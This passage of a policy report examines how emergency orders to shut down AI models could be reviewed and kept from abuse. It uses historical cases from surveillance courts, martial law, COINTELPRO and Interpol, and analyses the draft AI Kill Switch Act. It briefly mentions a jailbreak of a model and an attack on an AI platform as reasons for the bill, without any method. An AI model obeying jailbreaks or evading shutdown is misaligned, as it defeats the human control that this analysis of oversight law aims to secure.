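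An AI developer may be afraid to challenge an order if it needs government contracts, export licences, permits for data centres or visas for its engineers. Automatic review helps because the company doesn't have to start the case. But a frightened company might still tell the judge that it has no objection, and the judge would then hear only the government's side. The court could prevent this by appointing an independent lawyer to argue against every order. It could also accept short written statements from large customers, who may have less to fear from the government. The statements would cost little money, but reading them would take up some of the judge's 48 hours.

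### How far judges should defer

Judges often defer to the government on national security, accepting its assessment without fully re-examining it. They have good reasons to do so, since officials see intelligence that judges don't, and a judge who wrongly lifts an order may put many people in danger. But judges who defer to a forecast can easily end up accepting the facts behind it as well.

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. It accepted the military's claim that there had been no time to separate loyal people from disloyal ones. The commander's original report had said that lack of time was not the reason, but the War Department had that passage rewritten and ordered officials to burn the original copies. A researcher found a surviving copy in the early 1980s, and a court threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction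 in 1983.

The Anthropic rulings also differed partly because one court examined the government's factual claims much more closely than the other. The earlier distinction between facts and forecasts can guide how much judges defer, too. A judge should not defer at all on what the model did, but can defer more to officials on how likely a disaster is and on which of two adequate measures to use.

### Secret evidence and cleared advocates

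In 1948 an American military aircraft crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying it would reveal military secrets. The Supreme Court accepted this in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) without reading the report. The government declassified the report decades later. It described an engine fire and poor maintenance, and contained little about the secret equipment. At a minimum, a judge should read any document that the government wants to withhold.

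Even a judge who reads the secret evidence may not hear from anyone who can challenge it. Khan (2026) reported in *Appeal court finds confidential disclosure to judge, not appellant, appropriate* that in January a Canadian appeal court dismissed a civil liberties group's objection to information that only the judge would see. In some of these cases, Britain and Canada use special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearances. A special advocate meets the affected person, then reads the secret material and argues in a closed hearing. After reading it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission.

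This restriction would be a serious problem in an AI case. Suppose the secret file shows a model contacting the same foreign server 4,000 times. One of the developer's engineers might recognise this as a routine software update, but the advocate wouldn't be allowed to ask. British courts have dealt with similar problems in some cases by requiring the government either to disclose enough for the person to answer the main allegations or to stop relying on the secret evidence.

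An AI law could require the government to tell the developer which version of the model misbehaved, when it did so, what it was asked, and how it answered. The developer usually has these records already, so disclosing them seldom reveals a secret. The government could still hide how an intelligence agency learned of the problem. Courts would need to choose the advocates and arrange their security clearances in advance, because a clearance can take months. The judge, not the minister, should also decide whether an advocate can be removed during a case, since the 2025 orders against law firms included threats to their clearances.

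### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to approve intelligence surveillance that presidents had previously authorised themselves. The judges normally hear only from government lawyers, in secret. For surveillance of one suspect, this process is much like an ordinary application for a search warrant. But in 2006 the court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

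#### How "relevant" came to mean everyone's records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the National Security Agency had been collecting phone records in bulk since late 2001 on the president's authority. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court agreed to authorise this collection under section 215. In seeking that authorisation, the government relied heavily on the court's 2004 ruling, which allowed bulk collection of internet data under a different provision.

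The government argued that all the call records were relevant because investigators couldn't know in advance which calls would lead to a terrorist and needed every record to find the few that mattered. The same argument would justify almost any collection of records, and the board's majority called this reading of "relevant" circular and unlimited.

The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts could start with a suspicious number, look up every number in contact with it, and then repeat the search twice more on the numbers they found. If each number had contact with 100 others, one search could reach about a million numbers.

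Judges renewed the order roughly every 90 days and set detailed rules for using the records. But until August 2013, the court wrote no opinion explaining why section 215 allowed the programme. By then Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had revealed it to the press. Congress had twice extended section 215 while the programme was secret, and voters had no way to know what their representatives were extending.

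#### What the approval rate leaves out

Critics often call the court a rubber stamp because it has approved 99.97 per cent of applications. Clarke argues in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that this figure is poor evidence, because government lawyers often learn what a judge thinks in time to improve or drop an application. Judges also approved 99.93 per cent of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps.

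In his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, Walton (2013), the presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, reported that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters over three months. The judges intervened more often in section 215 cases, modifying 200 of 212 applications in 2012, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*. So they were reading the applications carefully, but they kept approving the bulk programme, and nobody in the hearings had the job of arguing that its legal basis was wrong.

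Former judges told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that they were comfortable hearing only the government on individual requests, but that opposing views would have helped them greatly when assessing new programmes. By the same reasoning, a judge could approve the suspension of one attacker's account after hearing only the government, but should hear opposing arguments before accepting a new reading of the shutdown law.

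#### What the programme achieved, and what changed

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, whom the FBI might have found anyway. The board split 3–2, according to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. The board saw no evidence that the officials involved had acted in bad faith, so penalties for misconduct would probably not have stopped the programme.

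The board could have done this work earlier, but it had no members from January 2008 to August 2012. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the bulk programme. Congress ended it the next month with the USA FREEDOM Act, which left call records with the phone companies and let the NSA request only those linked to a specific search term. The Act also created a panel of outside experts to advise the secret court on new legal questions, and required the government to publish as much as it could of the court's important rulings. In 2019 the NSA abandoned the narrower programme, which had cost about $100 million and produced unique information for the FBI twice.

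Outside lawyers can challenge a legal theory more easily than a false statement of fact. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four. Page could have corrected some of the facts, but he didn't know about the applications. A developer whose model has just been shut down already knows about the shutdown, so there is little reason to keep it out of the hearing for more than a few days.

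### South Korea, December 2024

At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and sympathising with North Korea. A military decree then banned political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all 300 Assembly members demands it. Martial law can restrict the executive and the courts, but the constitution gives the president no power to suspend the legislature. The opposition had 192 seats, so it could win the vote without Yoon's party if at least 151 of its members could get into the chamber.

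Police closed the gates, reopened them to members for about half an hour, and then closed them again. Some members climbed over the fence, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his own climb and asked the public to come, and thousands of people got in the way of soldiers and police. After soldiers broke into the building, staff blocked corridors with furniture and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. Woo still waited for the formal motion so nobody could later call the vote invalid. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to end martial law.

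The vote could easily have been prevented. The soldiers' helicopters arrived late because another command had delayed their permission to enter restricted airspace. A general later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have members dragged out of the chamber, which Yoon denied. Many soldiers seemed reluctant to use force. Most members of Yoon's party stayed away, some at party headquarters, where their leaders had told them to gather. If the party had held the majority, the vote might not have taken place.

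Yoon took more than three hours after the vote to announce that he would lift martial law, because the constitution required him to comply but set no deadline. Canada's *Emergencies Act* avoids this problem by ending a declaration on the day either house of parliament votes against confirming it, without any action by the government.

This kind of veto is useful against entrenchment, which most legislators can recognise without expert help. It is less suited to an order against one AI model, and *Chadha* rules it out in the United States. A shutdown law could still protect the legislature's ability to act. It could allow remote votes when members can't reach the building, and require a judge's approval before officials shut down any system that the legislature uses to communicate or vote. If that system were dangerous, the extra approval would delay the shutdown by a few hours.

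### Canada, 2022

In early 2022 protesters against Covid-19 restrictions filled central Ottawa with trucks and blocked several border crossings. On 14 February the Canadian government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act for the first time. It banned some public assemblies and required banks to freeze participants' accounts without a warrant. It ended the emergency nine days later. By then the House of Commons had approved the declaration, but the Senate was still debating it, according to the National Observer.

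#### The inquiry and the courts

The Act requires the government to open an inquiry within 60 days of an emergency's end and to give parliament the report within 360 days. The Public Order Emergency Commission, led by the judge Paul Rouleau, reviewed more than 85,000 documents and interviewed 139 people. In February 2023 Rouleau reluctantly concluded that the government had met the Act's "very high threshold". According to CPAC's *The Commission's Report*, he did not find the factual basis overwhelming and thought reasonable people could disagree.

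A Federal Court judge disagreed in January 2024 and ruled against the government, and three appeal judges unanimously upheld that ruling in January 2026. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) holds that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's legal authority, and that the measures violated protesters' freedom of expression and their right against unreasonable searches.

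Rouleau and the appeal judges disagreed largely about what counts as a threat. Rouleau thought the cabinet could reasonably have feared serious violence. The judges required evidence of bodily harm or physical damage to property, and held that blocking a road or a border crossing was not enough. They found little evidence of serious violence except at Coutts, a border town in Alberta where police had seized weapons. Police had dealt with Coutts under ordinary law before the government used the Act. Jain (2026), in *Canadian Courts Are Holding the Line on National Emergency Powers*, quotes the court's view that "more policing resources" were needed, not more legal powers.

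A missing document also counted against the government. Canada's intelligence service had advised that the protests did not meet the legal definition of a security threat. The final memo to the prime minister promised a more detailed assessment separately, but nobody wrote one before the declaration, as Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) recounts. (Its author helped the lawyers of one of the groups challenging the government.) The inquiry cleared the government, but a senior official admitted there that the assessment had not been written. The courts let the challengers use the inquiry's evidence, which helped them win.

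#### The appeal that is still to come

The government argues that the judges were "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). Judging an emergency decision by what officials learned later would be unfair, but the appeal judges said they were asking whether the cabinet had reasonable grounds at the time, and the promised assessment was already missing on the day of the declaration. The government's better argument is about deference. The judges gave the cabinet wide discretion over whether to use its powers, but much less over whether the legal conditions for using them existed.

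On 22 October the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*. The docket lists filing deadlines that run until May 2027 but no hearing date, so a final ruling on a nine-day emergency will take more than five years. The ruling may guide the next government, but it will come too late for people whose accounts were frozen. They had no procedure for challenging the freeze, and banks sometimes relied on news reports to choose which accounts to freeze. Someone who loses access to an AI service under an emergency order should have a quicker way to object.

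### Improving the review, and what it costs

Few judges can tell whether a test result is alarming, so they need technical experts. A court could keep a panel of experts and call on one within hours. As with hiring regulators, the main difficulty is that excluding everyone with a conflict of interest might leave nobody. Judges may also rely on an expert too much. In 1998 an appeals court removed the law professor Lawrence Lessig from the antitrust case against Microsoft because the trial judge had handed him too much of the decision. Experts should give their advice in writing, and the court should let both sides reply, which might add half a day.

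Publishing a summary of the reasons for an order would make it much harder to build up a secret interpretation of the law, as happened with section 215, but it could also help attackers exploit a flaw. The government could publish its legal reasoning within a day and withhold the technical details until the developer has fixed the flaw, or until a date the judge sets. Officials would then be tempted to write vaguely, so the judge should see the full version and approve the summary.

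Someone also has to preserve the evidence, including officials' messages and early drafts. The War Department's attempt to burn the wartime report shows why. Keeping a copy of a model's weights is cheap, but keeping users' conversations can seriously harm their privacy. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and the order covered new conversations for more than four months. An emergency order should cover only the conversations that show the suspected danger, plus a small random sample for comparison.

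#### Paying for mistakes

The Government of Canada must pay reasonable compensation to anyone who suffers a loss because of measures under the Emergencies Act. Applicants who are dissatisfied with the amount can appeal to a judge, but they must first give up their right to sue the government over the measures. The same condition in an AI law would let officials pay a struggling company to drop its case before a court could rule on the emergency order.

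Compensating developers for needless shutdown orders could be expensive. If eight of ten orders turn out to be needless, and each costs the developer $300 million, the public would owe $2.4 billion. Officials worried about the bill might leave a dangerous model running. A legislature could limit the expense by paying in full only for unlawful orders, a capped amount for honest mistakes, and nothing to a developer that caused the alarm by hiding evidence.

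#### Punishing bad faith

The Canadian Act protects officials from personal lawsuits over anything they do in good faith, and an AI law should do the same. In the first example in this report, an honest official should order a shutdown once the chance of danger reaches about 2 per cent. If fear of punishment makes the official treat a needless shutdown as five times worse than it is, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent, and the official would ignore some dangers that justify an order.

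Penalties should apply only to officials who lie to a judge, destroy evidence or knowingly use emergency powers for a forbidden purpose. Such misconduct is hard to prove, and easiest to prove against junior staff who leave written records. An FBI lawyer who altered an email during the Carter Page surveillance pleaded guilty and received probation. South Korea is an exception, since a trial court there sentenced former president Yoon Suk Yeol to life imprisonment in February 2026 for leading an insurrection.

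An American president can pardon an official who commits a federal crime, but a pardon doesn't cancel a private claim for damages. Letting companies sue officials who fabricate evidence would therefore be a useful addition to criminal penalties. But rich companies could use these lawsuits to intimidate honest officials, so a judge should have to find serious evidence of fabrication before a lawsuit can go ahead, and the government should pay the official's legal costs until then.

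## Detecting when an oversight body outgrows its mandate

Penalties for bad faith do little about mandate creep, because the officials involved usually believe they are doing their job. Sometimes they stretch the definition of the danger, as when judges accepted that every American's phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. Sometimes they reuse information they gathered for another purpose. Staff whose original work is running out also tend to look for more, because their jobs and budget depend on it. Outsiders, such as spy agencies, foreign governments or (as described earlier) the regulated industry, may also use an oversight body for their own ends.

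### The FBI's secret programmes

The FBI began COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", in August 1956 to disrupt the American Communist Party. According to *COINTELPRO* (1976), a report by the Senate's Church Committee, the FBI had evidence that the party was "blatantly" involved in Soviet espionage until the late 1940s. But Supreme Court rulings had made it almost impossible to prosecute members, so the FBI turned to methods it had used against foreign spies, such as planting news stories and having informants start quarrels at meetings.

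At first the FBI targeted only Communist Party members. In March 1960, headquarters told field offices to prevent communists from infiltrating other organisations, which ranged from the NAACP, a leading civil rights group, to a scout troop. The FBI then targeted people who merely took positions that communists also supported, such as school integration.

The FBI also started new programmes. In 1961 it added the Socialist Workers Party, apparently to be even-handed because it was already targeting the party's communist rivals, although it later conceded that the party had never engaged in organised violence. A 1967 programme against "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups" included Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference. In 1968, as the old communist left faded, the FBI added the New Left, which nobody at the bureau could define except as "more or less an attitude".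 The Church Committee suspected some empire-building. By contrast, a 1964 programme against the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups mostly kept to its named targets. The FBI credited its excellent informants, so an agency may be less likely to drift when it knows exactly whom it is targeting.

The FBI's files made the programmes easier to expand. The FBI was already investigating all five groups intensively, so it knew which marriages an anonymous letter might break up and which professor a tax audit would distract from politics. Headquarters approved 2,370 actions, more than half of them under the programme against the Communist Party, so anyone counting actions by label would have thought the FBI was mostly doing its original job.

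The FBI had told several attorneys general something about its activities, and had done the same with the Cabinet in 1958, but the committee found no record that any of them asked to know more. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another testified that he could not have stopped it. In March 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent stolen files to newspapers. The FBI closed the programmes the next month but still allowed similar actions in "exceptional circumstances", and the committee learned of three such actions.

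The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that required the FBI to have specific facts suggesting violence before it opened a full domestic security investigation. In 1978, Congress created the surveillance court described earlier. Nobody has since found a similar FBI programme on the scale of COINTELPRO. But later attorneys general loosened the guidelines, and in 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had investigated some environmental and peace activists on weak evidence.

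### British councils and the school place

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) set rules for covert surveillance by the police, the intelligence agencies and many other public bodies. It let local councils authorise their own staff to watch people secretly to prevent crime or disorder. Local Government Lawyer's *RIPA investigated* describes how councils also used the Act against people who let their dogs foul the pavement, which can be an offence, although many people associated such methods with terrorists and gangs.

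In 2008 the council in Poole, in southern England, followed a mother, her partner and their three children for three weeks because it suspected them of lying about where they lived to get a place at a popular school. The family learned of the surveillance from the council and complained to a tribunal, which ruled in 2010 that the council had not acted for a proper purpose and had breached the family's right to privacy. The council apologised but maintained that its overall use of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act had been "extremely limited", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case*.

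Professional Security reported that by about 2012, public authorities of all kinds nationwide had signed at least 30,000 authorisations for this type of surveillance. The campaign group Big Brother Watch counted about 8,500 operations by councils alone over two years.

In 2012, Parliament required councils to get a magistrate's approval for surveillance. The government also limited its use to offences that carry a sentence of at least six months, with an exception for underage sales of alcohol and tobacco, according to *Part 2* of the official notes on the 2012 Act. The six-month rule probably achieved more than the magistrates did, because a magistrate who hears only the council's side has little reason to refuse, while the rule automatically excludes offences like dog fouling that carry only a fine. An AI law could similarly set a minimum level of harm for using each of the oversight body's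 more intrusive powers.

### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to check that Iraq did not rebuild them. UNSCOM had no regular budget. Governments lent it equipment and supplied and paid almost all its staff, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a report by its successor, UNMOVIC.

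The lenders soon wanted something in return. In 1991 some American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington, until UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, stopped this. A much bigger operation began in 1996, when UNSCOM started sending pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to Baghdad by radio. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in them to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM's leaders had agreed to a separate operation that listened for Iraqi efforts to hide such weapons, but Washington did not tell UNSCOM's chairmen about the hidden antennas.

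Gellman relied on government documents and officials who would not give their names. Ekeus doubted the story, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM knew. Some of Gellman's sources said that Washington had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections and had thought discovery unlikely. A government that uses an inspectorate this way gets all the intelligence, but if the arrangement is discovered, most of the harm falls on the inspectors and every future inspectorate.

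UNSCOM had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so inspections had already stopped when the story came out. But the allegations contributed to the decision to replace UNSCOM, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry in *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*. The new body, UNMOVIC, employed its own inspectors and could receive intelligence from governments but not share any with them.

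Being independent meant that UNMOVIC needed time to recruit and train its own experts, and it acknowledged that governments had often lent UNSCOM their very best. Iraq, which wanted sanctions lifted first, kept inspectors out until November 2002 and worked on banned missiles in the meantime.

An AI oversight body will face the same temptation to borrow staff, because it will need people who can test frontier models at short notice, and intelligence agencies employ some of them. If it borrows staff from an agency, it should at least pay them itself and have its own managers decide what they may copy.

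### Interpol's notices

Interpol passes requests between the police forces of 196 countries. Through a red notice, a member country can ask all the others to find and provisionally arrest someone for extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in activities of a "political, military, religious or racial character". But member governments write the requests and can describe a critic as a fraudster or a terrorist.

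International bodies have long been used for purposes outside their mandates. In 1950, communist Czechoslovakia used the International Criminal Police Commission, now Interpol, to circulate notices for refugees who had escaped to West Germany on hijacked airliners. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, withdrew the FBI from the organisation in protest. Six years later, he approved COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert programme to disrupt domestic political groups.

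The best recent evidence comes from files that a whistleblower gave to the BBC and the French investigative outlet Disclose. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes* reports that about 86,000 red notices were active and that Interpol had published fewer than 10 per cent of them. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026) lists Russia as having the most in September 2024, with 4,817, followed by Peru and Tajikistan. These totals do not prove abuse, since a country may be looking for many criminals.

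Estimates of the rate of misuse depend heavily on which cases one counts. Defending its record in Euronews (2023), Interpol said that in 2021 it had refused or cancelled only 483 of 23,716 alerts (about 2 per cent) on human rights or political grounds. In 2024 its complaints commission removed at least 322 files, equivalent to about 0.4 per cent of active red notices. But close to half of the 194 Russian files that the commission reviewed that year broke the rules. People can complain only if they know about a notice, and those with strong cases are more likely to pay a lawyer, so half is probably too high for Russian notices in general. The 2 per cent figure is too low because it includes only the misuse that Interpol caught. Reviewing a random sample of notices would give a much better estimate.

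#### Reforms and workarounds

In 2016 Interpol set up a team of lawyers and police officers to check requests for notices before publication, and since 2018 the team has also reviewed older notices, according to Interpol's *Compliance and review*. Interpol can also restrict access for countries that keep breaking the rules. Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued* reports that the team refused or cancelled a record 2,462 notices and similar requests in 2024, up from 1,598 the year before. The increase could reflect more abuse, better checks or both. Only 194 of the refusals involved the ban on political and similar activities, and most had other grounds, such as missing information, according to Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024*.

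Some governments found ways around Interpol's checks. In August 2024 police arrested Veronika Tsepkalo, a Belarusian opposition figure, at the border between Albania and Greece because Belarus had reported her car as stolen. Interpol later deleted 83 Belarusian vehicles from its database. Russia used Interpol's messaging system to look for exiles. In March 2022 Interpol began requiring its headquarters to approve every Russian notice, and it later extended the controls to emails, but it has recently eased them, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*.

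Disclose's *Interpol Files* (2026) alleges that the complaints commission's former head was at the centre of a corrupt scheme to remove notices against at least 28 alleged criminals. In July, Interpol asked civil society groups for their views on reforming the commission's statute (*Call for contributions from Civil Society*). Interpol (2026) also announced a new "Silver Notice" for tracing criminal assets. It may well help to catch money launderers, but a government could also use it to target an exile's savings.

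### Warning signs for an AI oversight body

Outsiders could look for similar patterns in an AI oversight body if the law required it to publish the necessary figures.

| Warning sign | What to measure | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Orders outside the original hazard | Share of orders about dangers that the law doesn't name | A new danger that legislators should add to the law |
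| Repeated action against critics | Orders and inspections in the 90 days after public criticism, compared with other periods | Companies often criticise a regulator that is already investigating them |
| Similar risks treated differently | Share of similar test results that led to an order, for each company | One company fixed its fault and another refused |
| Secrecy | Share of orders still unpublished after 30 days | Developers haven't yet repaired the flaws |
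| Reversals on review | Share of a random sample of orders that outside reviewers would overturn | Evidence is often incomplete in the first hours |
| Reuse of company data | Number of transfers to other agencies, and the reason for each | Inspectors found evidence of an unrelated serious crime |

The oversight body shouldn't classify its own orders. The FBI filed Martin Luther King's organisation under "hate groups", and an AI oversight body could similarly file a dispute over a chatbot's politics under "loss of control". Someone outside the body should read the orders and decide which danger each one actually concerned.

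Reuse of data is easier to prevent than to measure. The law could apply UNMOVIC's one-way rule to the agency, letting it receive intelligence but not pass on what it learns inside AI companies. The rule would need exceptions, because an inspector might find evidence of a planned murder in a model's logs. A judge could approve them, and the agency could publish how many there were.

### How many orders it takes to see a pattern

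Suppose that five developers have equally serious problems equally often, and that one of them regularly criticises the oversight body. If the body is fair, each order has a 20 per cent chance of being against the critic. There is then about a 6 per cent chance that at least three of the first five orders will be against the critic, so such a result is weaker evidence of bias than it may appear. The chance that at least six of the first ten will be against the critic is about 0.6 per cent.

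In the table, a result counts as suspicious if a fair body would produce one like it less than 5 per cent of the time, which is a common statistical rule. The last two columns give the chance of detecting a biased body.

| Orders so far | Orders against the critic that should raise suspicion | Chance of noticing if the critic's true risk per order is 40% | Chance of noticing if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
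| 5 | 4 | 9% | 34% |
| 10 | 5 | 37% | 83% |
| 20 | 8 | 58% | 98% |
| 35 | 12 | 80% | Over 99% |

If a body targets the critic twice as often as it should, outsiders won't have a good chance of noticing until it has issued about 35 orders. At two shutdown orders a year, that would take more than 17 years. Outsiders should therefore also count inspections, demands for information and written warnings, which are much more common. But the calculation assumes that each decision is made separately, so five demands in one investigation should count as one.

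The 20 per cent figure matters as much as the number of orders. If the critic's models cause 40 per cent of the serious problems, a fair body would direct about 40 per cent of its orders at that company. Outsiders can't check that share from the body's own records, because a body that inspects the critic more often will also find more problems there. A better check is for independent testers to run the same tests on all five companies' models.

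Watching several warning signs at once also produces false alarms. If a fair body has a 5 per cent chance of triggering each of the six signs in a given year, and the signs are independent, it has a 26 per cent chance of triggering at least one. An unusual figure should therefore lead to a request for documents, which can settle the question much faster. Judge Lin could find retaliation in the Anthropic case after a single dispute because she had read the Pentagon's memo.

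### Who notices

Inspectors general, who audit government agencies from within, can read secret files without waiting for a leak. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had used 739 letters citing urgent circumstances to obtain phone records, sometimes when there was no emergency. Congress had ordered the review when it renewed the Patriot Act, so the inspector general had a deadline and a duty to publish. But inspectors general are vulnerable to being fired by presidents, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in one night in January 2025.

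Whistleblowers are useful when official figures don't show the pattern. Interpol publishes how many requests it refuses, but the breakdown by country came from the leaked files. An employee of an AI oversight body may know that managers dropped a case against one company and pursued an identical case against another. The law should let that employee take secret documents to the inspector general or a legislative committee without risking prosecution. The employee might have a grudge, so whoever receives the documents should check them against the full file.

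Journalists can force a subject onto the agenda, but they can't demand documents, and they sometimes hesitate to publish the ones they get. Many news organisations at first refused to publish the files stolen from the FBI in 1971. Legislators can demand almost anything, but they often don't ask until newspapers do. The FBI had told members of a House subcommittee about parts of COINTELPRO while it was running. The Church Committee's staff later studied more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents, which another committee could have requested years earlier. A fixed annual hearing on the six warning signs would give legislators a reason to ask before there is a scandal.

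Outsiders exposed the problem in all four cases, but this probably makes internal checks look worse than they are. If an auditor stops an improper programme in its second month, few people hear about it.

### When an agency becomes too timid

Clarence Kelley, a later FBI director, defended COINTELPRO by saying that for the FBI to have done less would have been "an abdication of its responsibilities to the American people". This was a poor defence of sending anonymous letters to people's spouses, as the programme did, but an agency can also do too little, perhaps because it fears another scandal.

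The 1978 law on intelligence surveillance later contributed to such a failure. In 1995 the Justice Department issued rules to stop prosecutors from using this surveillance to avoid the stricter requirements for criminal cases. Many FBI staff came to believe that intelligence agents could share almost nothing with criminal investigators. In late August 2001 the FBI was looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member who had entered the United States. A criminal investigator in New York asked to join the search, but headquarters refused because the information came from intelligence. The investigator emailed back that "someday someone will die". Thirteen days later Mihdhar helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

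The 9/11 Commission concluded that the rules had allowed the investigator to help search for Mihdhar. FBI staff had treated a limited restriction as a much broader one, partly because they expected more trouble for sharing too much information than for sharing too little. Nobody knows whether the FBI would have found him in time with the investigator's help.

The six warning signs could have the same effect on an AI oversight body, because it could score perfectly on all of them by never acting. In the earlier example, a test flagged about 24 of 1,000 alarms, and four or five of those were real. An agency that ignored all 24 would have no orders for a judge to reverse and no complaints from critics, but it would miss every real danger.

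An oversight body should also publish how many serious alarms it decided not to act on and how long each decision took. Staff who ask a lawyer whether a rule allows something should get a written answer within hours, so they don't have to guess. If outside reviewers examine ten orders a year, they should also examine ten serious alarms that led to no order. They should judge both by whether a reasonable official would have made the same decision on the evidence available at the time.

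## Testing two draft laws against these requirements

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has a sponsor from each party, the Democrat Ted Lieu of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who brought it to the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones each tried to add a similar power to a cybersecurity bill. The American bill and the British amendments are short enough to check clause by clause.

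### The sponsors' case for the Kill Switch Act

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) argues that AI systems now carry out tasks as well as answer questions, but that no law requires developers to keep a working way to stop them. It cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported such a requirement. Moran said AI should keep advancing, as long as people can still control it.

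The sponsors say the bill addresses two incidents, the attack on Hugging Face and the June jailbreak, over which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. The bill probably addresses only the attack, because its trigger doesn't cover a jailbreak that nobody has used. The bill also leaves export law as it is, so officials could send another letter like the one in June.

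If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Who decides, and about which companies

In the U.S. House of Representatives text dated 13 July, the Homeland Security Secretary gives the order through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. The CISA director is a weak check, because the director works for the Secretary and the president can dismiss both. President Trump dismissed CISA's first director, Christopher Krebs, in November 2020, after Krebs publicly rejected claims that the election was rigged.

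One department would therefore investigate the incident, declare the emergency, hear the company's first appeal and set the fine. The only step outside the department would be carrying out the order, which the company would do itself.

The Secretary would also decide which companies the Act covers. The bill's initial definitions cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system, and systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million. The Secretary would update both definitions within 90 days of the Act becoming law, and annually after that. Regular updates make sense as training gets cheaper, but the bill doesn't limit how far the Secretary can change the figures, and it lets the Secretary consider any factor that seems relevant. If the only AI company earning between $300 million and $500 million were a critic of the government, the Secretary could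 lower the threshold to $300 million.

Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it, so other people would probably notice. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that CISA would also decide which incidents count. But the July text doesn't let anyone redefine those incidents, which is an important limit on mandate creep.

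### What the Secretary could order

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It "may include" stopping inference, ending user access, suspending particular accounts or shutting the system down. The sponsors say the bill would establish a graduated response, but the text only requires the Secretary to consider mandating one. The bill mentions throttling a model, disabling one capability and reverting to an earlier version only in that provision. The words "may include" probably let the Secretary order these milder measures anyway, but they also leave room for measures the bill doesn't mention, such as a government-written system prompt.

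The clause on accounts is the easiest to misuse. Companies must be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as posing a *risk* of a covered incident, or of a violation of the law or the company's terms of service. The clause itself only requires companies to have this ability, but an emergency order may include any of these suspensions, so after an incident the Secretary could try to add unrelated accounts. Terms of service are often so broad that almost any busy customer is at some risk of breaking them. A newspaper that lost its account this way couldn't use the bill's appeal procedure, which is only for the company that received the order.

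The bill has one good safeguard against secrecy. A company that receives an order must, as far as practicable, tell its users about the order and how it might affect them. The Secretary must also send Congress a report naming the company, the determination behind the order and each action ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. The bill also does not require the Secretary to give the company reasons or evidence.

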